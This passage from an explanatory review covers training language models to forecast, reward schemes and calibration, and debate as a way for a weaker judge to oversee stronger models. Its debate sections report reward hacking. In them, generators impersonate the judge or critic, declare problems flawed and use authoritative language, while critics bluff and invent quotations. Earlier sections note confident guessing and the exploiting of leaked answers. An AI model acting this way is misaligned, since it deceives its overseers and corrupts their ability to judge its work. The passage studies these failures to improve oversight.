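| Trained with GRPO, without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax is an algorithm that subtracts a baseline from the reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Both trained models learned from 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 questions that an automatic system had written. When a model was trained with ReMax on the Polymarket questions alone, a single forecast scored 0.199. Training on eleven times as many questions and combining seven forecasts improved the score by only 0.009 in total.

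### Questions that models write from the news

People write too few forecasting questions for very large training runs, so developers have begun to generate them from news articles. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) took news published up to a fixed date and had an automatic system write questions about what would happen next. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used later news to decide how each event had turned out. It never saw the forecasts and stayed fixed during training. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 of these questions and tested it on later events. The reward was the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule.

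| Model | Brier score, Metaculus (293 questions) | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated (500 questions) | Calibration error, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

People write the questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, so the gain there did not come only from learning the generator's style. But the untrained model was hardly better than always answering 50%, and a model that starts there can improve a good deal just by learning that most of the events people ask about don't happen.

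Turtel and colleagues argue that Gemini's mistakes only add noise, because Gemini isn't given the forecasts. That holds for random mistakes. But if Gemini tended to record "no" when an event got little press coverage, the forecaster would learn that tendency and look well calibrated when scored against outcomes that Gemini recorded.

Forecasting questions written by a language model can give away their own answers. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-V3 to write about 745,000 short-answer questions from 248,000 articles, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. More than 40% of the questions that passed the first checks still contained the answer. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions got worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question.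 Training improved the model once the leaks were removed, and 10,000 questions that had passed every filter improved it more than 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

About 52,000 questions remained. Training another 8-billion-parameter model on more of them kept improving its accuracy and Brier score, so using more compute to write and check questions can improve forecasts. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines in March 2026, describes a similar experiment in which the gains stopped. Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 generated questions, using the Brier score as the reward. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, and further training did not help. Always saying 18.8%,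 the share of similar events that had happened in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3.

In all these experiments, other software gathered the news before the model saw the question. Ye and colleagues instead trained a model, GLM-4.5-Air, to do its own searches and forecast the same event on several dates. Its Brier score on Polymarket questions fell from 0.731 to 0.626. (These scores add up the errors over all possible outcomes, so they are much higher than those above; equal probabilities would score 0.771.) Given the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one. It was still 0.035 better with no articles, so part of what it learned was a better starting guess. Using articles found by the trained model instead of the untrained one improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016.

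### Self-play or self-generated data

In Turtel and colleagues' first method, the model generates its own training data, which is then scored against real outcomes. They call this self-play and compare it to AlphaGo Zero, but the two forecasts in a pair don't respond to each other as moves in a game do, and the model doesn't set its own problems. None of the other forecasting systems uses self-play either.

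| Work | Source of the questions | What the trained model produces | How the answer is settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, preference training | People on Polymarket | Pairs of forecasts | The event |
| Turtel and colleagues, Brier reward | People on Polymarket and an automatic system | Forecasts | The event |
| Turtel and colleagues, questions from news | An automatic system | Forecasts | The event, as Gemini reads the news |
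| Chandak and colleagues | Mostly DeepSeek-V3, from news | Answers with a confidence | The news article, with a model comparing answers |
| Mantic | Language models | Forecasts | The event |
| Ye and colleagues | People on Polymarket | Searches and forecasts | The event |

A true self-play version would also train the proposer to write questions that suit the forecaster, which is harder in forecasting than in mathematics. R-Zero rewards its proposer for questions that the solver gets right about half the time. In forecasting, a proposer could earn the same reward with questions about coin tosses, which the forecaster would call correctly half the time and learn nothing from. The proposer would need a reward for questions on which the forecaster could still improve, and one outcome per question isn't enough to identify them.

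### Right-or-wrong rewards and confident guessing

The same scoring can teach a model to state its confidence on questions that already have known answers. Most training and testing on such questions instead uses right-or-wrong grading, which always favors guessing over saying "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

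Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to both stages of a model's training. In the first stage, the model learns from text, and a person's name doesn't help it work out a birthday it has not learned. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers usually optimise for tests that give no credit for doing so. Suppose two models know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and a guess at any of the rest has a one-in-ten chance of being right. The model that always guesses scores about 64 and ranks above the one that admits ignorance, which scores 60, even though the guesser states about 36 falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main tests are scored, because a few extra tests for falsehoods would not outweigh the main ones.

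One remedy is to give partial credit for "I don't know". If that answer earns 0.2, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 20%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate partial credit can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. But partial credit teaches the model a single cut-off, whereas a Brier term teaches it to use the full range of probabilities. In Damani and colleagues' experiment with missing paragraphs, adding a Brier term nearly closed the gap between confidence and accuracy and barely reduced accuracy.

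That reward works less well on very hard questions. An honest attempt beats giving up, but its average reward is the square of its chance of being right, so a 5% chance earns 0.0025. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on their forecasting questions with this reward, about 40% of its answers were "Unknown" with almost no confidence. They then added a second reward for correctness, which raises the average reward for the same attempt to 0.0525. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy rose without worsening the Brier score. Training on correctness alone gave worse scores than stating 0% confidence every time.

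Under the second reward, the model guesses more often but labels its weak guesses with low confidence. This doesn't make it less truthful as long as readers see the stated confidence. An application that displayed only the answer would make weak guesses look like confident claims.

### A confidence game without training

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, tried to improve a model's stated confidence without changing its parameters. The model first plays 50 rounds of a credence game, in which it answers a four-choice question about a common misconception and states its confidence c, from 25% to 99%. It then learns the right answer and its score:

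- 30 × log₂(4c) if it was right
- 30 × log₂(4(1 − c)/3) if it was wrong

An answer given with 90% confidence earns 55 points if right and loses 87 if wrong. At 99%, it earns 60 or loses 187. The scoring rule is proper, so the model does best on average by stating its true chance of being right. After the game, the researchers add the record of it before every new question and tell the model to think step by step.

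They tested four models on three sets of questions. The table gives averages over all of them.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the game nor step-by-step reasoning | 63.5% | 0.311 |
| Game record only | 62.6% | 0.279 |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 77.8% | 0.166 |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 |

The headline result is a 58% reduction in calibration error, but most of that comes from step-by-step reasoning. Some of the models had been giving wrong answers with high confidence, and reasoning made more of those answers right. Combining the game record with reasoning helped further, but the models got no better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. They may mostly have learned to lower their confidence overall. The model plays against a scoring table, with questions and answers that people wrote, so the game is not self-play.

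### When the model's knowledge changes

A training loop changes what a model knows, so confidence that was well calibrated in one round may no longer be in the next. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of three open models saved at different stages of their original training. They applied methods for estimating a model's confidence, including some they had trained on earlier versions, to later versions.

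Ordinary calibration tests can hide the problem, because a method can do well by identifying which questions are hard. Suppose an early version of a model doesn't know the capital of a small country and a later version does. A method that rates the question as hard will assign low confidence to both versions' answers, even though the later one is right. The researchers therefore collected questions that one version answered correctly and another got wrong. A method can do well on these only by detecting what each version knows.

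A method's score is the chance that it gives a right answer more confidence than a wrong one. On all the questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, with one 8-billion-parameter model, a method based on how likely the model was to produce its answer scored 0.886, nearly matching the 0.890 of a method trained on the same versions of the model used in the test. On the questions where the versions differed, the two methods scored 0.760 and 0.825. Training on several versions at once helped, probably because it discouraged shortcuts that worked for only one version.

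These models were learning facts from text, and none was in a self-play loop. A loop that applies a Brier reward every round would keep correcting the model's confidence. The risk is greater if developers calibrate a model once and then keep training it with right-or-wrong rewards.

### Slow feedback and leaked answers

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, but a forecast about something three weeks away takes three weeks to score, however much compute the developer has. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains on open questions and waits for the results. Most developers instead use backtests, in which they ask a model about events that happened after its training data ends. Feedback is immediate, but the supply of questions is limited to events between that cutoff and the present. Newer models are trained on more recent news, so old questions become less useful.

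Developers cannot easily reuse questions either. Turtel and colleagues trained their model on each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes taught it the outcomes instead of how to forecast. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) had already proposed repeatedly training a model on its own best forecasts, but only "until training data is exhausted".

Another way to get quick feedback is to use market prices as the target. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), a thesis, treats them as the best available estimate of the true probabilities. A price of 70 cents carries more information about a probability than a single yes-or-no outcome. But Xu et al. (2026) observe in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that using market prices instead of outcomes trades random error for bias. A model trained on prices also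 learns the market's mistakes.

Backtests can also leak answers. A news site may update an old article after the event, and a search engine may then return it under its original date. The choice of questions can also leak answers. If a test made before 2030 includes only resolved questions, and one asks whether a minister will resign before 2030, its presence shows that the minister resigned. Turtel and colleagues kept only test questions whose scheduled closing date had passed, and used OpenAI's o3 to find news that should not have been available. Chandak and colleagues gave their model no news from the month before an event resolved. Leaks make a model look better than it is in tests, and they reward it for finding leaks if they occur in training.

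### Few independent events and distant questions

Compute can produce many questions about one event, but they all depend on the same outcome. If a model forecasts an election in ten regions and happens to favour the party that wins nationally, one lucky guess may make it look right ten times. Ye and colleagues trained on 3,965 combinations of event and date, covering only 1,028 events.

This makes small calibration errors hard to find. Suppose the true probability is always 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 90%. It takes about 80 independent events for the second forecaster's average loss to exceed the first's by twice the standard error. If the second forecaster says 75% instead, it takes about 1,300. Training has the same difficulty, and Xu et al. warn that rewarding a model based on a single outcome can also teach it reasoning that merely rationalises what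 happened.

The shortage is worst for distant events. The questions in *Future-as-Label* covered events a few days to several weeks away. Nobody can yet score forecasts about 2028, so Chandak and colleagues checked whether their model's long-range forecasts were consistent with each other. For instance, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100%. They report that training improved consistency by 44% on one measure and 19% on another. A post about the same model, *OpenForecaster*, gives overall improvements of only 15% and 4%, and violations of the 100% rule worsened by 46% and 37%. Even perfectly consistent forecasts can be wrong, so these results are weak evidence of whether good calibration over weeks extends to years.

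### AI systems and human forecasters

The best AI forecasters now compete with the best people in some tournaments, but the evidence comes partly from the companies that enter. Mantic entered the Metaculus Cup, a contest for amateurs and professionals, in the summer and autumn of 2025. Mantic reports in the post for Thinking Machines that its autumn entry beat the combined forecast of the Metaculus community and most of the professional forecasters. That entry combined extensive automated research with ordinary language models that Mantic had not trained on forecasting outcomes. The underlying models have improved in the year since.

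The crowd still beats trained models in the direct comparisons. Polymarket's Brier score of 0.151 was much better than the 0.190 that Turtel and colleagues achieved in 2025. In October 2026, Ye and colleagues reported that every model they tested did worse than the crowd on events from March to May of that year. On a geometric average, their best trained model gave the actual outcome about two thirds of the probability that the crowd gave it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they did not train, did slightly better, at about 70% of the crowd's probability. These were not the strongest models available by October, and they could read only a fixed collection of news, whereas people betting on Polymarket could use anything they knew.

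A forecaster that is less accurate than the market can still provide information that the market price lacks. Turtel and colleagues simulated buying one share on each test question where a model's forecast differed from the market price. After subtracting one cent per trade for costs, the trained model made $52 and o1 made $39. Mantic likewise found that its trained model made different errors from most leading models. The best combination of five forecasts used two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

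## Debate: two copies of a model argue before a weaker judge

For most questions people ask a language model, no program can check the answer and no event will settle it. Someone has to judge the answer, which gets harder as models come to know more than their judges. Wen and colleagues (2025) also found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, can teach the model to write convincing but false answers.

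Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed helping the judge by having a second copy of the model argue back. A debate goes like this:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They are free to give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and decides which debater said the most useful true things.
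5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training makes each better at winning.

After training, developers can use the answers from step 2 without holding a debate. Irving and colleagues point out that Go already fits this pattern. A novice can't tell whether AlphaZero's move is good, but another copy can show a reply, the first copy can answer it, and so on until the novice only has to count the score. Because debate is a two-player zero-sum game, ideal self-play would reach a minimax strategy, as in Go, but that strategy might not be honest.

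The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of the passport or the express service, but can weigh each point once a debater raises it. The exchange also stays short, because the debaters follow one line of argument instead of listing everything about both places.

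### What a perfect debate could settle

Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they require. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. Alone, H can solve the problems in the class P. If a model may offer an answer x for H to check, they can together solve the problems in NP, such as puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. A debate adds replies. Alice has a winning argument if

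∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

which means that she has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until H accepts her answer to question q. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debate solves every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

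Counting primes shows how this works. There are six primes below 16, but Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and she claims four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob knows that the upper half contains only 11 and 13, so he challenges that half. Alice splits it again, and after four splits in total she is left claiming that 15 is prime. The judge only has to add small numbers and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. Twenty splits are enough for the numbers below about a million.

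The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited compute, and that the judge never errs on the final statement. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy for this reason, and they list several ways real debates could fall short. For example, people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Training might also go in circles. Both debaters could become honest and lose the ability to refute lies, and then one could start lying again and win for a while.

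"AI safety via debate" tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest player and a liar each named a digit and then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest player won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if the liar did not have to commit to one digit. The players couldn't lie about the pixels, so the experiment tested whether a liar could mislead the judge by choosing which pixels to show, not by making false statements about them.

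### Flaws that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob wins because he knows which half Alice is lying about. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes trials with human debaters and judges in which the honest debater often couldn't find the error. A dishonest debater could build an "obfuscated" argument, one with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

Suppose a number is the product of two enormous primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. A fast test shows both debaters that she is wrong but doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors into intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. To show which, he would have to find a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that for such numbers. The security of RSA encryption depends on this. If Bob guesses, he will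 probably challenge a true claim and lose. Training would then reward an answer that both debaters know is false.

One solution is to avoid this repeated splitting. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the side with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its compute is limited. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form a human could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this written argument can be far too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

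### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the splitting but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice becomes the prover and Bob the estimator.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim under debate is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into q subclaims that would settle it.
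3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. The protocol draws a set of true and false values from them at random and works out whether those values would make the original claim true.
4. Alice is rewarded if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named.
5. Alice picks a subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged, and steps 2 to 4 repeat. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

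Apart from a factor that grows each round, Alice's reward is a(o − p), where p is Bob's earlier probability, o is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false, and a is +1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 otherwise. If Bob said 90%, Alice says "too high", and the claim comes out true only 60% of the time, her average reward is 0.3, the size of Bob's error.

Now suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 0.1 and she gains little. If she repeats the trick on that subclaim, his error shrinks to about 0.01, so Bob wins even though neither debater can find the flaw.

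This makes an honest prover's task harder, because Bob can also cast doubt on true subclaims. Her argument therefore has to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. Overturning the majority would take flaws in a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. An ε of 1/4 can therefore change the conclusion with certainty, so ρ is 4. If an argument fails whenever any one of its 100 steps fails, a 1% chance of error at each step could be enough to guarantee failure, so ρ is 100.

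Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument, whose subclaims she can answer, has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of splitting. Against a dishonest prover, there is an estimator with comparable compute that holds the payoff to at most

(chance that the prover's answer is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an error that shrinks as the estimator gets more compute. Developers could therefore tell from the prover's average payoff whether training had worked. The protocol also rejects some true claims, namely those with only unstable arguments, because it can't distinguish them from false claims argued in the same way.

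The bound in the proof allows more compute than "comparable compute" suggests. The estimator's compute grows as 2^(3q)/η², and η has to be small next to the honest prover's payoff. With ρ at 4 and six levels of splitting, that payoff is about 1/16,000, so 1/η² is at least 270 million. The formula is an upper bound, and real debates might need much less. The theory is also still being revised, and the July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language-model agents on this kind of game, using long texts and questions with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

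### Experiments up to 2024

Most early debate experiments with language models gave the debaters an advantage by hiding information from the judge. The debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge doesn't, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. The debaters can show the judge verified quotations from the story. These experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong.

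Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges reach the right answer, and that debaters optimised to be more persuasive helped more. Kenton and colleagues (2024) then tried debate on tasks in which nothing was hidden from the judge, and found that it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

These experiments used debaters that had not been trained to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) showed that training the debaters could also help judges decide more accurately, although an earlier attempt had produced no significant gain. But the researchers assigned the sides, so a debater had to defend a wrong answer half the time. The results don't show that the model's own answers became more accurate.

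### Google DeepMind's training experiment

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model acts as judge and supplies the reward. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems similar to those in the AIME competition. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that was not updated during training. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the test problems. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

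One round works as follows:

1. The model, as generator, reasons in private and writes a solution.
2. The same model, as critic, reads the problem and the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads all three and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. If a share r of the verdicts favour the generator, the generator earns r and the critic earns 1 − r. With six favourable verdicts, they earn 0.75 and 0.25.

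In the baseline, the judge sees only the solution. A third version, trained with RLVR on the known answers, shows roughly how well training could go. The two versions with a judge used the known answers only for measurement, not for training.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | 73.7% |
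| Known answers | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

of the accuracy lost by using a judge instead of the answers. This figure is less precise than it looks, because it divides one small difference by another. If the true peak with debate were 73.7%, the share would be 23%. The known-answer result also comes from a single training run, compared with three runs of the baseline and four of debate. The researchers put the probability that debate beats the baseline at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident, since their calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

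The critic made a larger difference after accuracy peaked. Accuracy stayed near its peak for the rest of training, whereas without a critic it fell while the reward kept rising. This is more useful than two extra points, because developers without known answers can't see the peak, so they don't know when to stop. Training on majority votes had the same problem.

### How the judge held up

To follow the judge during training, Kenton and colleagues measured how well its verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

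MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FP count the right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN count the wrong and right answers that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose a generator gets 70 of 100 math problems right, and the judge accepts 60 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.66 and the MCC is 0.64. Later, the generator still gets 70 problems right, but the judge accepts 68 of the right answers and 21 of the wrong ones. The average reward rises to 0.89 and the MCC falls to 0.40.

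That is roughly what happened in the baseline. The MCC declined steadily as the generator learned to get wrong answers accepted. It used authoritative language, declared problems flawed, and inserted comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

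With a critic, the MCC held steady for much longer and the impersonation did not appear. The generator still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out steps that the solution had skipped, which the judge found convincing. It also learned to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but this seldom won a majority. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did. Most of the critics were told to confirm correct solutions, but they learned to ignore this instruction because they were not rewarded for following it.

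Other ways of helping the judge failed. Showing it two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster reward hacking, and making the generator write in numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. A critic that did not train alongside the generator gave results similar to or worse than the baseline's. This suggests that self-play itself matters. However, Gould and colleagues (2026) found that optimising the critic added little when they approximated training by picking the best of several outputs.

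Kenton and colleagues also trained on only a fifth of the problems. With less data, mathematical skill carried over to new problems much less well, but the ability to persuade the judge declined less. This is probably because each problem needs different mathematics, while a trick that fools the judge on one problem will work on almost any other.

### An extra round for a weaker judge

Debate can help people oversee models far more capable than they are only if it works when the judge can't solve the problem itself. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. They then compared the baseline, the debate with one critique, and a longer debate in which the generator could answer the critique.

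The longer debate kept the judge's verdicts accurate the longest, followed by the shorter debate, then the baseline. With the rebuttal, the generator became almost as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a single critique. A rebuttal did not help the normal judge, probably because one critique was already enough to keep it accurate.

The debates were less reassuring. The critic often bluffed before the weakened judge, inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the generator had misread the problem. The generator responded with capital letters and accusations. It still got better at mathematics, even when it was instructed to give wrong answers. Training soon overrode that instruction, presumably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. This is a fairly mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct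 than one following an instruction.

### When the critic exploits the judge

In early trials, Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of critiques. The critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge tended to favour whoever wrote more. The researchers then capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised longer ones. This kept the game balanced, though the critic sometimes still had an advantage at 150 words. However, some real errors take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and protocols, debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

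Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment and saw that happen. Their critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. In their longest debates it would first agree that a solution looked right, then denounce it in its final statement, when the generator could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
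|---|---|---|
| Generator and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debaters' own model |
| Problems | Hard enough that the model still had much to learn | Easier ones that the model had largely mastered |
| Limit on a critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens (words or pieces of words) |
| Last word | Critic, or generator if there is a rebuttal | Critic |
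| Judge during training | Stayed accurate much longer than without a critic | Rejected more and more right answers |
| Generator's accuracy | Rose and stayed high | Rose |

Several things differ at once, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. The length limit probably did, because Kenton and colleagues' critic came to dominate in the same way without one. The difficulty of the problems may matter too. A critic that raises only genuine errors can win at most 5% of debates if the generator is right 95% of the time, but 30% if the generator is right 70% of the time. To win more than that, it has to mislead the judge. The judge's strength seems to affect the pace of the decline, which was slower and milder when Wells and colleagues used the debaters' own model as the judge.

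Their generator still became more accurate as the judge got worse, because the generator only needs a right answer to have a better chance of being accepted than a wrong one. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the critic's influence later lowers those rates to 40% and 10%. The judge now rejects most right answers, but a right answer is still four times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one. A judge that accepts too many wrong answers is a bigger problem for the generator's training than one that is too harsh on everything. The harsh judge would still be a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right.

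### Human judges and AI judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) that the value of a debate depends on who is judging. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the true statement and another defended the false one, each in three turns of at most 100 words. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

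Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. With a single adviser instead of a debate, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. Debate therefore improved judges' accuracy, but only to moderately better than a coin toss. When groups of judges decided by weighted vote, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The researchers also asked some people about a related claim that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this could easily be due to chance.

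Results for AI judges were mixed. Without an induced belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. That drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help. In panels made up of copies of one model, a minority with the right answer yielded to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong answer, even when the correct minority had started out more confident.

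This doesn't contradict Kenton and colleagues' result, because the two experiments tested different things. Carro and colleagues tested whether one debate between untrained debaters corrects a judge's mistake. Kenton and colleagues tested whether the judge's verdicts stay informative while training keeps pushing the generator to exploit them. A critic could leave a fresh judge no more accurate than before and still stop the generator from learning to impersonate it. The subject matter also differs, since a judge can check a disputed step in a calculation but can't work out from the debate alone what American policy on supersonic aircraft was in the 1970s.

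Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debate on code, logic and mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and found that it beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Kenton and colleagues report that the three also found that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. These findings could explain some of the failures with small judges, but they don't obviously explain Claude Sonnet 4's decline, since that model was already a capable judge.

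Even a critic that can tell right solutions from wrong ones may have trouble convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the known answers and rewarded it for labelling solutions as right or wrong, which it learned to do reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or that the judge too rarely changed its verdict in response to the critic.

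### Questions without checkable answers, and calibration

All the evidence that debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate comes from mathematics with known answers. Developers would need debate for other tasks, such as open-ended research, summarising long documents and making judgements about values. Kenton and colleagues expect these to be harder, because the judge has fewer ways to detect that a plausible argument is wrong.

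Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, held debates on 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions. These questions have no correct answers, so they measured which debater won. Models were more persuasive when defending positions they had consistently chosen beforehand. The researchers take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the result concerns honesty, not truthfulness, because a model would also argue more persuasively for a mistaken belief. Less encouragingly, models that could choose a side tended to pick the one the judge was said to favour, and the second speaker had a significant advantage when the debaters took turns.

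Some methods called debate reward agreement, so they need no judge. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a model read each other's reasoning and revise their answers, and training favours the reasoning behind the majority answer. This raised scores on several tests, but no copy in such a debate is rewarded for exposing an error that the others share.

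Calibration is also untested. Kenton and colleagues measured the accuracy of the generator's answers and the judge's verdicts, but not how well the generator could estimate its chance of being right. Their reward doesn't encourage it to express doubt, because an answer given with 60% confidence is easier to attack than the same answer stated as fact. The share of favourable verdicts can't be used as a measure of confidence either, because in the baseline it rose while accuracy fell. Irving and colleagues had suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if it was overstated. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator gives probabilities, but the proof guarantees only that the prover can't find errors in them. In the example with ten subclaims, the estimator is well calibrated when it gives each a 90% chance of being true, even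 though it can't tell which one is false.

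## Peer prediction and consistency: rewards without known answers

Debate still depends on a judge who can tell sound arguments from unsound ones. Economists have looked for ways to do without a judge, because companies often pay for information they can't check, such as whether a customer enjoyed a meal. A flat fee gives customers no reason to be careful or honest. Paying them to agree is worse, because someone with an unusual experience then earns more by hiding it. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which pays people according to how well their answers help predict other people's answers.

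### An example with two diners

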